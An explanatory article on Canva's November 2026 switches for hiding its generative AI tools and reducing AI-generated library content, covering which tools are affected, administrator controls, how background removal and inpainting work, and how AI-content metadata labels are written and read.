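# Canva's switch for turning off generative AI

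## What did Canva change in November 2026?

Canva is an online service that people without design training can use to make graphics, presentations, documents and other designs. On 19 November 2026, the Australian company gave users of its Free and Pro plans two new settings. One hides Canva's generative AI tools, which produce new pictures, text or layouts, usually from a written request. The other reduces the amount of AI-generated material users see when they search or browse Canva's templates and images. Both settings are free, and neither takes effect until the user changes it.

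### Who uses Canva, and on which plans

A Canva user typically starts from a template in a web browser or on a phone, such as a birthday invitation or a sales pitch, then changes the words, swaps the pictures and downloads the result. Canva became known for social media graphics, but Gordon (2026) reported in September, in *Canva's productivity push is starting to gain traction*, that people have also used it to make 4.5 billion presentations and 1.4 billion documents. They add nearly 3,000 presentations every minute. Canva has offered a suite of office tools since 2022, and it added spreadsheets and coding tools in 2025. A change to its AI features therefore affects many people who don't consider themselves designers.

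Canva was founded in 2012, is based in Sydney and is privately held. It put its 2025 revenue at $4 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Conrad's *‘We’re Still Only 1 Percent of the Way There’* gives the latest detailed user count, which is from the end of 2025. Canva then had 265 million monthly users, a fifth more than a year earlier, and 31.2 million of them were paid users. Fewer than one in eight users were on a paid plan, so a setting only for paying customers would have missed most of the people who use Canva. Growth has since slowed. On 4 November 2026, two weeks before the new settings appeared, chief executive Melanie Perkins told staff that a restructure would affect 1,271 people, or 22 percent of the workforce, according to Xinhua's *Australian design company Canva restructure to impact 22 pct of workforce* (2026).

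How much AI a Canva user gets and who controls it depend on the user's plan. Free and Pro are for individuals. Pro adds features including the full range of AI photo tools. It cost from $120 a year in July 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Canva Is Quickly Amassing a Collection of AI-Based Photo Editing Tools* (2025). Teams, Business and Enterprise are for organisations, and Education is for schools. On those four plans, an administrator who manages the account can decide what its members may use. Canva also has a plan for nonprofit organisations.

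Canva's AI features differ considerably between plans. In April 2026 Canva introduced Canva AI 2.0, a version of its built-in assistant that makes designs through conversation. The user describes the result by typing or speaking, and the assistant picks the tools and assembles the design. It can turn a single request into an advertising campaign, according to BusinessWorld's *Canva AI 2.0 brings agentic, automation features to power end-to-end design process*. Canva's help pages listed the new version's features for the Pro, Teams, Business and Nonprofit plans. Free and Education users had the earlier version and some separate tools with monthly usage limits, including Magic Write, which drafts text. Free users therefore have fewer generative tools to hide than Pro users, but the same setting hides them on both plans.

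Users on every plan can draw on Canva's content library, a collection of templates, photos, graphics and other elements for their designs. Some of this is stock imagery, and some comes from outside contributors, including designers and illustrators whom Canva pays when people use their work. A small part is AI-generated, some of it by Canva itself. AI-generated material can therefore enter a design in two ways. A user can generate a picture with one of Canva's tools, or pick one from the library that somebody else generated earlier. Each of the two settings covers one of these routes.

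### Generative AI and assistive editing tools

Generative AI is AI that produces new images, text, video, code or layouts. Users usually ask for the result in writing, but not always. Canva's Magic Expand, for example, extends a photo beyond its frame. If a photo of a dog on a beach is cropped so tightly that hardly any beach is left, Magic Expand can widen it by adding sand and sea that the camera never recorded. The new parts may look plausible, but they show only what could have been there.

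Assistive editing tools also use AI, but they work on material already in the design and, according to Canva, create nothing new. For example, given a photo of a dog on a beach, Background Remover identifies which parts are dog and which are beach, then removes the beach and leaves the dog from the original photo.

Both tools depend on AI, since telling wet fur from wet sand is hard for a computer. But Canva distinguishes between tools that create new material and tools that select from existing material, and the new switch hides only the first kind. Another company could reasonably have chosen a different distinction, and a user who objects to all AI may not care about this one. Much of the confusion in the early coverage came from overlooking Canva's distinction.

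### What individual users could do before

Until November, individual users had no comparable way to turn off generative AI. Canva told users on its help pages that its assistant, Canva AI, "is a core feature and can't be fully turned off". People in a team or a school could ask their administrator for changes, but people with personal accounts could only avoid using the tools.

Administrators, by contrast, could already choose who in their organisation was allowed to use AI features such as Magic Write and Magic Design (a tool that produces layouts), as Canva's *Setting up group or class permissions* explains. The same set of permissions let a school or an employer restrict sharing, publishing and access to outside apps.

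These controls left some AI in place, even for organisations. According to Canva's *Change access to Magic and AI features*, an administrator's change applies to new designs, but the AI features remain available in older designs where somebody has already used them. Canva's help assistant also remains after an administrator disables it, but it then answers only questions about Canva and stops giving design advice.

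### The announcement of 19 November

Canva presented the change as "AI Controls" in a post on its newsroom site. The company calls the generative AI switch "Generative AI Control" and the library setting "AI-Generated Content Control", according to *Canva משיקה את AI Controls* (לנגרמן, 2026), a report for the Israeli technology site Gadgety. Canva said it was responding to creators who wanted to design on their own or to limit AI's part in their work. It also said that people had by then used its AI tools more than 38 billion times. That total is for its AI tools in general, so it doesn't show how often people use the ones that the switch hides.

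TecStudio's *Canva libera controles para ocultar recursos de IA generativa* (2026), which draws on a report by the Apple news site 9to5Mac, gives the fullest early description. The generative AI switch is called "Enable generative AI features" and is among the permissions in a user's settings. Turning it off hides the generative tools across Canva. These include Magic Expand and image generation through Canva's chatbot, according to gen-ai.news' *Canva Adds Toggle to Disable Generative AI Features* (2026). The library setting is in a different part of the account menu and affects the templates and elements that Canva shows in search results and recommendations. Users can reverse either choice at any time.

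Both settings give individuals a kind of control that administrators of Business, Enterprise, Teams and Education accounts already had. Canva charges nothing extra for them, and Free users get them on the same terms as Pro subscribers.

Canva's generative features are on until the user opts out. The library also shows its usual mixture of content until the user asks for less AI-generated content. These defaults considerably limit the change's reach, because the people who benefit are those who already know the settings exist and care enough to look for them.

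The switch worked in at least one early test. On 20 November, Cristiano Ghidotti reported in *Canva fa un passo indietro sull'AI*, on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, that it was already live for all accounts, including free ones. Ghidotti found the switch in the settings and turned off the generative tools with one click. The tools for removing a background and for moving an object within a picture were still there. The test confirms that the offer to Free users was real, and it is better evidence than a retelling of Canva's own post, but it cannot establish that every account in every country had the switch that day. Washenko (2026), in *Canva will let users switch off most generative AI*, described the settings on 19 November as still rolling out.

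### Two misreadings

The news spread quickly in a misleading, shortened form. Foley (2026), in *Design software Canva's latest advance is an 'AI off' switch*, used a phrase in the title that many readers will have taken literally. A summary in gen-ai.news' *Canva Now Lets Users Turn Off Generative AI Features* (2026) said users could turn the generative features off "entirely" and filter AI-generated material out of the library. Other writers were more careful, including Collins (2026), who added in the headline of *You can now turn off AI content and features on Canva* that the change "won't stop everything".

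The switch hides Canva's generative AI tools but, by design, leaves its assistive AI tools available. Users can still cut a dog out of a beach photo with Background Remover, or use Magic Grab to select an object in a photo and move or resize it.

Washenko wrote that users can now switch off "most" of Canva's generative AI. That is accurate if Background Remover and Magic Grab count as generative, because both remain available. Canva doesn't classify them as generative, so it wouldn't count them as exceptions. The disagreement is probably more about vocabulary than about how the software behaves. Still, TecStudio wrote only that "compatible" features disappear, so the switch may not remove every generative tool in Canva.

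The other mistake concerns the library setting, which reduces AI-generated content but does not remove all of it. The option's wording is "showing less AI-generated content", and Punto Informatico stated that the setting limits such material without excluding it. The setting changes only what Canva shows while someone searches or browses the library, and leaves existing designs as they are. An AI-generated background that a user placed in a poster last year will still be in the poster.

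Some coverage also treated the two settings as one. The first of the gen-ai.news summaries describes a single toggle that disables the tools and also reduces AI-generated material in the library. TecStudio and Punto Informatico both describe two controls in separate places, and Punto Informatico checked the menus directly, so their account is more reliable. Anyone who wants as little generative AI in Canva as the company now allows therefore has to change both settings. If a teacher turns off only the generative AI switch on a personal account, a search for a picture of a forest may still return the usual proportion of AI-generated images, and the teacher can put one into a worksheet without using a generative tool. A colleague who changes only the library setting will see fewer of these images but will still have Magic Expand in the editor.

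## How do you turn the AI off, and what disappears?

Canva's generative AI switch is in the account settings, not in the editor where people use the tools. According to TecStudio, a user opens the profile menu, chooses Settings and then Permissions, and turns off "Enable generative AI features". The generative tools then disappear from the workspace, and turning the switch back on restores them.

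The menus vary between users. In the Italian version that Punto Informatico tested, Permissions is called "Autorizzazioni". Canva has also been changing its navigation gradually, and users who can't find their profile photo on the homepage should look under "More", according to Canva's *Manage your privacy preferences*.

People who use Canva both privately and at work can switch teams from the account menu, and the settings they see can depend on which team is open. Canva's *Setting up permissions for your team* tells administrators who can't see their controls to check that they have the right team selected. A freelancer looking for the personal switch should probably check this too, since a client's administrator controls the permissions in the client's team.

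### Which tools the switch hides

Early reports named only two of the tools that disappear, Magic Expand and image generation through Canva's chatbot. Canva has many more generative tools, so a fuller list has to be partly inferred from what each tool does.

The best guide to what the switch hides is Canva's list of AI features that administrators can restrict for groups of members. It has sixteen entries, some of which seem to overlap. They include Magic Write, Magic Design, the image generators Magic Media and Dream Lab, and Canva Code, which writes code for interactive pages. All of these produce new material, so the switch should hide them if Canva applies its own definition of generative AI consistently. But the list doesn't exactly match what the personal switch covers, because it omits Magic Expand.

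| Tool | What it does | With the switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation in the chatbot | Makes a picture from a request | Hidden |
| Magic Expand | Extends a photo beyond its frame | Hidden |
| Magic Media, Dream Lab | Make pictures from a description | Probably hidden |
| Magic Write | Drafts text | Probably hidden |
| Magic Design | Produces layouts | Probably hidden |
| Canva Code | Writes code for interactive pages | Probably hidden |
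| AI Background Generator | Makes a new background from a description | Probably hidden |
| Relighting | Changes the light in a photo | Unclear |
| Text to speech | Reads the user's text aloud in an artificial voice | Unclear |
| Background Remover | Cuts the subject out of a photo | Stays |
| Magic Grab | Selects an object so that it can be moved | Stays |

The AI Background Generator is easy to confuse with Background Remover. With the generator, the user types in the background they want and Canva produces it, as PetaPixel described in 2025. The switch is therefore likely to turn off the generator but not the remover, even though a user may think of them as parts of the same job.

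Relighting and text to speech are harder to classify as generative or not. A relit photo shows the same people and objects, but the AI has to work out how they would look under light that wasn't there. Text to speech uses words the user has already written, but the voice is new. Canva could consistently classify either tool either way, and users can only find out by turning the switch off and checking whether the tool disappears.

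It is also unclear how much of the chatbot remains. gen-ai.news reported that image generation through it stops, which doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot disappears. Even an administrator's ban leaves the help assistant in place, so a user who turns the AI off may still see a chat box even if the switch has worked.

Hiding the tools may also remove some of the prompts for Free users to pay for more AI. According to Canva, each plan has a monthly AI allowance, and Free users who use theirs up can't generate with any tier until the next month. Free users also see a Pro badge on Ultra, the most powerful tier, because only paying customers can use it. If the switch hides the menu for choosing a tier, it hides that badge too.

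### Phones, Affinity and other places the switch may not reach

TecStudio and לנגרמן both describe the tools as disappearing across Canva, but neither mentions the phone apps. The switch probably works on phones too, since an account setting would normally apply wherever the user signs in. But Canva tells team administrators to manage their permissions through a web or mobile browser, without mentioning the phone app, so this isn't certain. Someone who can't find the switch in the app can try a browser, then check whether the tools have gone from the app.

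Canva also has AI tools outside the editor. According to its help text, people can generate pictures, turn text into voiceovers and remove backgrounds without starting a design, either on separate web pages or through Quick Tools on the homepage. Those pages ask the user to sign in, so Canva could apply the switch there, but it is unknown whether it does.

The switch is more likely to miss apps made by other companies. Many of these run inside Canva, and some generate images or text. In team accounts, administrators control these apps separately from Canva's own AI features. Canva Education also has a separate control for generative AI apps, which are off for students until an administrator enables them. If the personal switch works the same way, it will hide Canva's image generator but leave another company's generator available in the apps menu. Users can avoid opening that app themselves,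 but a parent setting up a child's account can't count on the switch to block it.

Affinity, the professional design software that Canva bought in 2024, has its own Canva AI tools, which can fill in, expand and edit pictures, and generate images and vectors (drawings that stay sharp at any size). Canva says free accounts don't include these tools, so whether the switch covers Affinity matters only to paying users. Canva has managed access to Affinity's AI tools separately before. In its help text of September 2026, it said that only administrators and teachers in Education accounts could use them, and promised administrators more control over student access later. A Pro user therefore can't safely assume that a setting in Canva changes anything in Affinity.

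Two people with different settings can work on the same shared design. The early descriptions of the switch cover only what it does for the person who changes it. It probably doesn't remove tools from a collaborator's screen, so a collaborator who still has them could presumably add a generated picture to the design. People who need a design to be free of generated material will have to agree on that with everyone who can edit it.

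Turning AI off with the personal switch may not remove it from older designs. Canva's help text noted that an administrator's ban leaves AI features available in designs that already used them, and the personal switch is in the same Permissions area, so it may have the same exception. לנגרמן's description of tools disappearing from the workspace suggests otherwise, but it is too general to settle the matter. The quickest check is to open an old design in which Magic Write was used and see whether the tool is still there.

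### What administrators can do that individuals can't

An individual has one switch for all of Canva's generative tools. An administrator can turn each feature on or off separately and, on some plans, do so for each group of people. For instance, a company could allow Magic Write and forbid Canva Code, but a Pro user who wants only Magic Write has to keep both or turn both off.

Administrators open the same Permissions page, go to the "Magic and AI" tab and choose one of three options for a feature: "Everyone", "Select roles and groups" or "No one". On the Enterprise, District and Campus plans, they can restrict a feature to a named group, such as "Leadership" in Canva's example. Team administrators always keep access to features restricted this way.

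To prevent accidental changes, Canva lets only team administrators add or remove members once a group has permissions attached, and nobody can join through a shared link. This also stops employees from getting around a ban by joining a group that is allowed to use the tools. In large organisations, an administrator for the whole organisation can set defaults for every team and prevent team administrators from overriding them. Enterprise administrators can also review a log of past permission changes, according to Canva's *Manage access and feature controls for your organization*.

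Canva enables its AI features for every member of a Teams or Business account until an administrator restricts them. In Education accounts, students start with only three: Magic Media, Dream Lab and Magic Insights. This default is more cautious than the one for individual adults, although it still includes two tools that generate images.

Some institutions have gone much further. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) kept Magic Studio, Canva's suite of AI tools, off for its members while its security staff tested whether allowing it would break university policy. UCSF's *canva frequently asked questions* gives data security as the reason. For an institution, turning off AI can be an ordinary decision about risk, even if nobody there objects to AI-generated pictures.

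Members of a managed team have little control over whether they see the AI tools. Canva explains that if an administrator has turned off Canva Code, for example, a member who wants it has to ask for it. Canva announced the personal switch for Free and Pro users, so an employee on a Business plan whose administrator leaves AI on has no documented way to hide the tools for themselves. They can ask the administrator to turn the features off for everyone or, on an Enterprise plan, to leave them out of the groups that have access.

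### Making a poster with the switch off

Suppose a Free user who has turned generative AI off is making a wide poster for a choir concert. The user wants it to include a photo of a singer, cut out from its background, and a short description of the concert.

With generative AI off, the user can no longer ask Canva for a picture of a singer in a candlelit church. They can instead upload a photo from a rehearsal or search the content library. The library is much smaller for Free users than for Pro users, who get more than 100 million premium photos, videos and graphics, according to Xavier University's *canva pro vs free*. It may still include AI-generated pictures of singers, because a separate setting controls what it shows.

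Next the user wants to remove the rehearsal room behind the singer. The switch leaves Background Remover on, but the Free plan may not include it. Canva's help texts from September 2026 conflict on this. One gives Free users a limited number of uses each month, while *Remove photo and video backgrounds* describes the tool as part of the paid plans. Xavier University and CustomCat, a company that prints designs on clothing and other products, also list it as missing from Free. The user will have to try it. If Canva asks for an upgrade, CustomCat's *How to Remove the Background from an Image Using Remove.bg* recommends a free website that removes the background automatically. The user can then upload the result to Canva. Someone who would rather avoid automatic tools can put the photo in one of Canva's frames, which crops it to a shape and hides most of the room.

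The rehearsal photo is tall and the poster is wide, so the photo leaves empty space on both sides. Magic Expand could fill that space with more of the room, but the switch hides the tool. Xavier University's comparison suggests that this user has lost nothing, because the Free plan doesn't include AI image expansion. The simplest replacement is to put the cut-out singer on a plain colour, or on a wide photo of the church where the concert will be. Enlarging the rehearsal photo until it fills the poster also works, though it may cut off the singer's hands.

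With the AI off, the user can't ask Magic Write for a few lines about the programme, which they could otherwise do up to a monthly limit. They write the lines themselves, using Canva's ordinary text boxes and fonts. On the Free plan, they can't use the choir's own typeface with or without AI, because only Pro users can upload fonts.

The loss of layout help is probably the easiest to make up for. Magic Design would have suggested arrangements, but Free users still have more than 250,000 templates. The user picks a concert poster, replaces the photo and text, and adjusts the layout until the date is readable from across a street. If the choir then wants a square version for social media, the user has to start a second design and copy everything over, because the resizing tool is also reserved for Pro.

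A Pro user making the same poster would notice the switch more. They would certainly have Background Remover, and the plan would normally include the resizing tool, but they would lose Magic Expand, which they had been paying for. To fill the space beside the singer, they would have to find a wider photo or briefly turn the AI back on.

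## Why do Background Remover and Magic Grab stay on?

A Pro user who turns off generative AI keeps Background Remover because, Canva says, the tool creates nothing new, which is very nearly true. That claim is harder to defend for Magic Grab, because moving an object exposes a part of the scene that the camera never recorded and that has to be filled in.

On its help page for Background Remover, Canva calls the tool "an everyday editing tool, and not a content generator". The page also gives a looser test for when a design's metadata (information stored in the file beside the picture) should carry an AI label. To require the label, a tool has to create entirely new content or significantly change what is there, as Magic Media and Magic Edit do. A tool that invents a little would fail a strict rule against creating anything new, but might not change the design enough to require the label.

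### How a computer cuts out a subject

A digital photo is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, usually from 0 to 255, for the brightness of its red, green and blue. To cut out a singer, a model first estimates which pixels show the singer and which show the room. It learned to do this from many photos whose correct outlines were already known.

A plain yes or no for each pixel gives a hard edge, as if someone had used scissors. This looks worst around hair. A strand of hair is often narrower than a pixel, so the pixel records a mixture of the hair and whatever is behind it. Good background removal therefore has a second step, called matting, in which the model estimates the share of each pixel that belongs to the subject. The usual symbol for this share is α (alpha), and the mixture follows a simple formula:

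observed colour = αF + (1 − α)B

F is the subject's own colour and B is the background's. At one pixel on the edge of the singer's hair, the camera recorded 150 for one of the three colour values. The model estimates that hair fills 60 percent of the pixel, so α = 0.6, and that the wall behind has a value of B = 60. The wall contributes 0.4 × 60 = 24, which leaves 126 for the hair. Since the hair fills only 0.6 of the pixel, its own value is F = 126 / 0.6 = 210.

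The tool can now store 210 as the hair's colour and make the pixel 40 percent transparent. On a white poster, whose value is 255, the pixel becomes 0.6 × 210 + 0.4 × 255 = 228. If the tool had kept the recorded 150 as the hair's colour, the result would be 192, and the singer's hair would have a dark edge left over from the rehearsal room wall.

The tool has put a number in the picture that the camera did not record at that spot, which is strictly something new. The number is also partly a guess, because a colour photo gives three equations for each pixel (one each for red, green and blue) but there are seven unknowns (α, three values for F and three for B). The model has to estimate the rest from neighbouring pixels and its training. If it had set α to 0.5 in the example, the hair would have come out at 240.

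But the recorded value limits the guess, because once the model has estimated α and B, only one value of F fits. The tool also recalculates few pixels. If the singer's outline is 3,000 pixels long in a 1,000 by 1,000 photo and the mixed band is three pixels wide, it recalculates about 9,000 pixels, or 0.9 percent of the photo. All of them depict hair or clothing that was really there. Canva doesn't explain whether its remover corrects edge colours this way. A simpler tool would leave the fringe as it is, so it would invent even less.

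Background Remover also makes different mistakes from a generator. If it misjudges the photo, it may cut off a singer's ear or leave part of a chair attached to the singer, but it can't add a second microphone. Users can correct such errors with a "Restore" brush, which brings back parts of the original. If the tool can't find a clear subject, it may leave the photo unprocessed.

Ordinary software also changes pixel values. Canva shrinks any uploaded photo of more than 10 million pixels to that size after removing its background. Shrinking normally blends neighbouring pixels, so it can change values throughout the picture, including in the middle of the singer's face. Few people would call that generating a face. If "new" meant any pixel value the camera didn't record, Canva's rule would exclude resizing, which needs no AI.

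### Why Magic Expand is different

If a user widens a photo from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 1,500 by 1,000, Magic Expand has to supply 500,000 pixels, a third of the finished picture. The camera recorded nothing for these pixels, so the formula for the hair has no observed colour to start from, and Magic Expand can add any plausible strip of room.

According to Canva, Magic Expand matches the original's colour and style and offers several generated versions to choose from. One version may put a door beside a singer and another a bookcase, and nothing in the photo shows which is right. Background Remover returns a single result because it looks for an outline that is already in the photo.

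PetaPixel's *Canva Adds New AI Tools with Magic Studio* (2023) described Magic Expand as letting users "recover what's out of the frame". That is misleading, because there is nothing to recover unless the user cropped a wider original, in which case undoing the crop would be better. Canva's competitor Adobe also counts this kind of tool as generative. Its *Expand images with generative AI* describes a feature that can generate the missing parts of an image to fit a new layout.

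Software can widen a photo without generating anything. Photoshop Elements, Adobe's photo editor for home users, has an "Extend Background" feature that relies on an older tool for changing a picture's proportions. It works with the pixels already in the picture, but it can bend things that should stay straight. Adobe's *Distorted Image* shows a person whose left arm came out distorted even though the user had marked it for protection. Canva's distinction therefore depends on how a tool does a job. A feature that stretched the rehearsal room's wall could reasonably stay on, while one that invents more wall has to be turned off.

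### What fills the gap behind a moved object

Magic Grab starts much like Background Remover, by separating an object that the user has clicked on or brushed over. But it also keeps the background, according to Canva's *Make your photo selectable and customizable with Magic Grab*.

Keeping the background causes the difficulty. If the singer stood in front of a bookcase, the camera didn't record the books behind them, so the photo has no information to fill the gap when the user drags the singer to the left. Canva doesn't mention in its instructions what fills the gap.

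Magic Grab fills in the background behind the object it lifts, according to two descriptions from outside Canva. All Things How's *How to Use Magic Grab in Canva to Edit Any Image*, an undated tutorial for an early version, explains that AI automatically fills the subject's old position to blend with the rest of the background. Koalabites' *Canva*, a newsletter post by someone who uses the tool to clear buttons out of screenshots, says that it lifts the selected area off the image and replaces the background under it, decently but not perfectly. Neither writer had access to Canva's code, and the early version could grab only the main subject, while the current one can grab any object. Still, they agree on what a user sees, and it is hard to imagine how else the tool could leave no hole in the background.

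This filling is called inpainting. Li, Lu and colleagues, students at Brown University, built a tool that removes objects from photos in three tasks. It recognises the objects, finds the exact area of the chosen one (segmentation) and inpaints the gap. The first two tasks select part of the photo, as the first step of Background Remover does, but the third has to create pixels that the original photo doesn't contain.

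Older inpainting methods spread the surrounding colours inwards or copy patches from elsewhere in the photo. Newer ones use a generative model, which can continue a bookshelf behind the missing singer and put books on it. Canva's method isn't public. According to the tutorial, AI does the filling, which suggests a learned model but doesn't prove that it is the same kind as the one behind Magic Expand. Whatever the method, the filling shows what could have been behind the singer. By the definition of generative AI that Canva applies to Magic Expand, an AI model that fills the gap is generating.

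Li and colleagues also noticed that the filling involves a choice, since more than one filling is possible. They complained that Magic Eraser, Google's tool for removing objects, fills in details automatically and doesn't let the user describe what should be there.

How much of the image Magic Grab generates depends on what the user does with the object. If a rectangular object in the same million-pixel photo is 200 pixels wide and 300 tall, moving it well to one side leaves a gap of 60,000 pixels, or 6 percent of the photo. Moving it only 50 pixels to the right leaves a strip of 15,000 pixels to fill, because the object still covers the rest of its old position. If the user enlarges it in place, it covers the whole gap and no filling is visible. Even the largest of these gaps is far smaller than the half a million pixels that Magic Expand added.

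The number of pixels is a poor guide to how much the filling matters, though. On a beach, 60,000 pixels of extra sand will bother nobody. But if an area of the same size had a shop sign or another person's face hidden in it, the tool has to make up letters or features, or leave them out.

Users can also delete an object after grabbing it with Magic Grab. Canva has a separate tool for removing objects, Magic Eraser, which deletes whatever the user brushes over. It isn't clear whether the generative AI switch hides Magic Eraser. If it does, users could still get almost the same result by grabbing the object and pressing delete.

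Canva's claim that its assistive tools create nothing new is therefore too strong for Magic Grab. It would be more accurate to say that the tool mainly selects and moves things, and generates only what it needs to fill the gap they leave. Punto Informatico's test of the switch didn't establish whether the filling works differently when generative AI is off. Canva could make its claim true by leaving the gap blank when a user has turned generative AI off, but many photos would then have an ugly hole, so presumably no one would want the feature in that form.

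### Other places to draw the line

Canva could have based the switch on whether a tool uses a learned model (software trained on examples), adds pixels, adds meaning, or takes a written request. Each rule would have hidden a different set of tools.

| Tool | Hide any learned model | Hide any new pixels | Hide any new meaning | Hide any written request | Canva's switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background Remover | Off | Off, if read strictly | Usually stays | Stays as a button | Stays |
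| Magic Grab | Off | Off when it fills a gap | Depends on the photo | Stays | Stays |
| Upscaling (enlarging a photo) | Off | Off | Usually stays | Stays | Unclear |
| Magic Expand | Off | Off | Usually off | Stays | Hidden |
| Magic Edit | Off | Off | Depends on the request | Off | Probably hidden |
| Magic Write | Off | Stays, as it makes text | Off | Off | Probably hidden |

A ban on learned models is the easiest rule to state, and it would suit someone who objects to all AI. But it would also disable parts of Canva that users think of as ordinary software, because they may never see the word AI when using them. For example, in 2021, Canva engineers described using machine learning to estimate how far away each part of a photo is and which parts stand out. In 2025, they compared models for finding a similar image to replace one in a design.

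The rule about new pixels works poorly for upscaling, which PetaPixel listed among Canva's photo tools in 2025. Doubling a photo's width and height turns one million pixels into four million, so at least three quarters of the result is new. That is a much larger share than in the Magic Expand example, yet the enlarged photo shows the same singer in the same room. Canva would also need a second rule for text tools such as Magic Write, since a paragraph of text adds no pixels to a photo.

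Whether a tool adds meaning is probably closer to what people care about. An invented face adds far more meaning than extra sand does. But the answer depends on the picture, so Canva couldn't decide it once for each tool. An edit can also change a picture's meaning without inventing anything. Someone can use Background Remover to cut a politician out of a photo of a dinner, then place them, pixel for pixel, in a photo of a riot. The resulting picture is false even though the tool created nothing.

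Written requests are a poor guide to which tools are generative. A rule based on them would leave Magic Expand on, because the user only has to choose a size, yet it is one of the tools that Canva most clearly counts as generative. The rule would also turn off some very modest edits. Paying users can type "Remove background" to Canva's chatbot and get the same kind of cut-out that the button gives. With Magic Edit, the user brushes over part of a photo and describes what to add, according to Canva's *Use Magic Edit to add, replace, and modify photos*. But PetaPixel gives "brighten the subject and add a little bit of warmth" as a possible instruction, and a person could do that with two sliders.

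None of these rules is clearly better than Canva's for every user. Canva's rule has the advantage that people can mostly predict whether a tool will stay on from what it is for. Its weak point is Magic Grab, an editing tool that probably uses generation in one of its steps.

### Is the line only a matter of definition?

Other companies use the words "generative" and "editing" differently. Microsoft (2024) named the object remover in its Designer software "Generative Erase", although the tool removes things from images, such as a stranger in a holiday photo. A few weeks later, Microsoft (2024) presented Generative Erase and its own Background Remover together as "AI editing features". So Microsoft treats one tool as both generative and editing, while Canva's switch depends on those being separate categories.

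Canva hasn't always separated these editing tools from generative ones. It launched Magic Grab and Magic Expand together in Magic Studio in 2023, and its 2025 photo editor offered grabbing and expanding in one collection of AI tools. The AI label was useful when Canva was selling these features, but now that some customers want less AI, it is useful to call Background Remover and Magic Grab editing tools. The distinction may still be real, but this is a reason to check it against what the tools do instead of relying on their names.

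In Canva's defence, people may object much more to invented content than to automatic selection. Cutting round a singer's hair by hand is tedious, and a designer who leaves this to a computer still decides what the poster shows. People have long removed backgrounds by hand, so the software replaces labour without changing the kind of picture produced. Someone who turns off image generation because they want to design for themselves could consistently accept automatic selection.

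There is limited evidence for this view. Canva has said it added the settings because creators asked to work on their own, and TecStudio reported Canva's statement that users had asked for an easier way to find material made by people. Both requests are about who makes the content. On its help page, Canva also asks users to get in touch if their designs were flagged as AI after they had used only Background Remover. Their complaints suggest that they don't think of a cut-out as AI content, although some may just have wanted to avoid the label. All of this evidence comes from Canva, and none of it measures how many people would want Background Remover hidden too.

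The defence also doesn't answer every objection to AI. People who worry about how companies obtained the photos used to train their models have as much reason to ask about Background Remover as about an image generator. The same goes for people who worry about the electricity the models use, though a cut-out probably needs less of it than a generated picture. Both groups would need a switch that covers all tools using learned models, which Canva doesn't offer.

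People who object only to invented content can mostly avoid it by using Magic Grab carefully. They can enlarge an object in place, so that it covers the gap it leaves. To move a singer somewhere else, they can cut the singer out with Background Remover and put the cut-out on a real photo of another room. Flipping an object is riskier. Koalabites suggests flipping a car that faces the wrong way, but a car's bonnet and boot have different shapes, so the flipped car will leave slivers of the gap uncovered, and the tool will fill them.

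## Will a design made with the switch off be labelled as AI?

A design made entirely with the switch off probably won't be labelled as AI, because Canva reserves the label, a note in the file's metadata, for AI-generated content. According to לנגרמן's report of the announcement, Background Remover and Magic Grab stay on but don't add the note, so social networks shouldn't mistake an edited design for a generated one.

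Canva is a little more cautious on its help page for Background Remover, where it says that using the tool on its own "shouldn't" lead sites such as Instagram or TikTok to mark a post as AI content. Canva can't promise more because it controls only what it writes into the file. Other software may add to the metadata or remove it, and each website decides what to show.

### What an AI label contains

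Two overlapping standards cover most AI labels. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Adobe co-founded, maintains one of them, Content Credentials. This standard is meant to help people understand where a digital file came from, including whether a person made it, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

Software that follows this standard attaches a manifest, a set of statements about how the picture was made. It also computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's content, and signs the manifest with a cryptographic key. A checking program can later recompute the hash, which won't match if someone has changed the picture. If someone has changed the statements, the signature check fails. The record is therefore hard to forge, but it can be incomplete, because a program that ignores the standard adds no entry.

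Adobe says the record in its apps can include the application, the AI model and the time of use. It can also show whether AI generated the whole picture or only modified it.

The other standard comes from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media. Its metadata has a field called Digital Source Type, which records how a picture came into being. These are the values that matter most for a Canva user:

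| Digital Source Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Created using Generative AI | A picture from a trained model | A singer generated from a written request |
| Edited with Generative AI | A picture that a model has partly filled in or extended | A rehearsal photo with extra wall generated at the side |
| Algorithmically-altered media | Correction by an algorithm that leaves the main content alone | A sharpened photo |
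| Human-edited media | Changes that a person makes with non-generative tools | A photo that someone has brightened by hand |
| Computational capture | A photo that a camera assembles with an algorithm | A phone photo merged from several exposures |

Background Remover doesn't clearly match any of these. It changes a photo more than sharpening does, but a person starts it and it generates almost nothing, so Canva can reasonably leave out both of the generative AI values. One of them may apply to Magic Grab, though. IPTC introduced what is now "Edited with Generative AI" for pictures in which an AI has filled a gap or extended the edges. If Canva uses a generative model to fill the space behind a moved object, that value applies to the result, but Canva's rule leaves the design unlabelled.

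Whether a tool can read the value also depends on where software writes it. IPTC recommends that image generators put it in the file's ordinary metadata or in a C2PA manifest. IPTC pointed out that Google's Pixel 10 phone used only the manifest, so only C2PA-compatible tools could read the value. A picture may therefore contain the value even if a general metadata viewer shows nothing.

Canva calls its own label "AI-generated content metadata" and doesn't name a standard on the help page. It discusses the label in connection with Instagram and TikTok, so those sites can presumably read the format. TikTok announced in May 2024 that it would label posts automatically using Content Credentials, according to Fortune (2024). That suggests Canva uses C2PA, but it could be writing the IPTC field instead or as well.

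Users can test this by comparing a design made with the switch off with a picture generated by Magic Media. They can download both and open each file in Adobe's Inspect tool, which reads C2PA records, and in an ordinary metadata viewer. Without the generated picture for comparison, an empty result for the design might only mean that the checker can't read Canva's label.

### How websites read labels, and how files lose them

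A website that supports one of these standards checks uploaded files for the metadata. According to CEPIC, a picture industry organisation, Pinterest cites the IPTC standard and may label an image when it detects that AI generated or modified it. Google shows the Digital Source Type in its Photos app alongside details such as the file name. Adobe adds no visible label and leaves the display to each site, so the same file can have a label on one site and none on another.

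A label can also disappear before anyone sees it. A screenshot is a new file that copies only the visible picture, so it lacks the original's metadata. Saving a picture again can also remove the metadata if the program doesn't copy it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* describes the metadata as cryptographically secure "but easily stripped".

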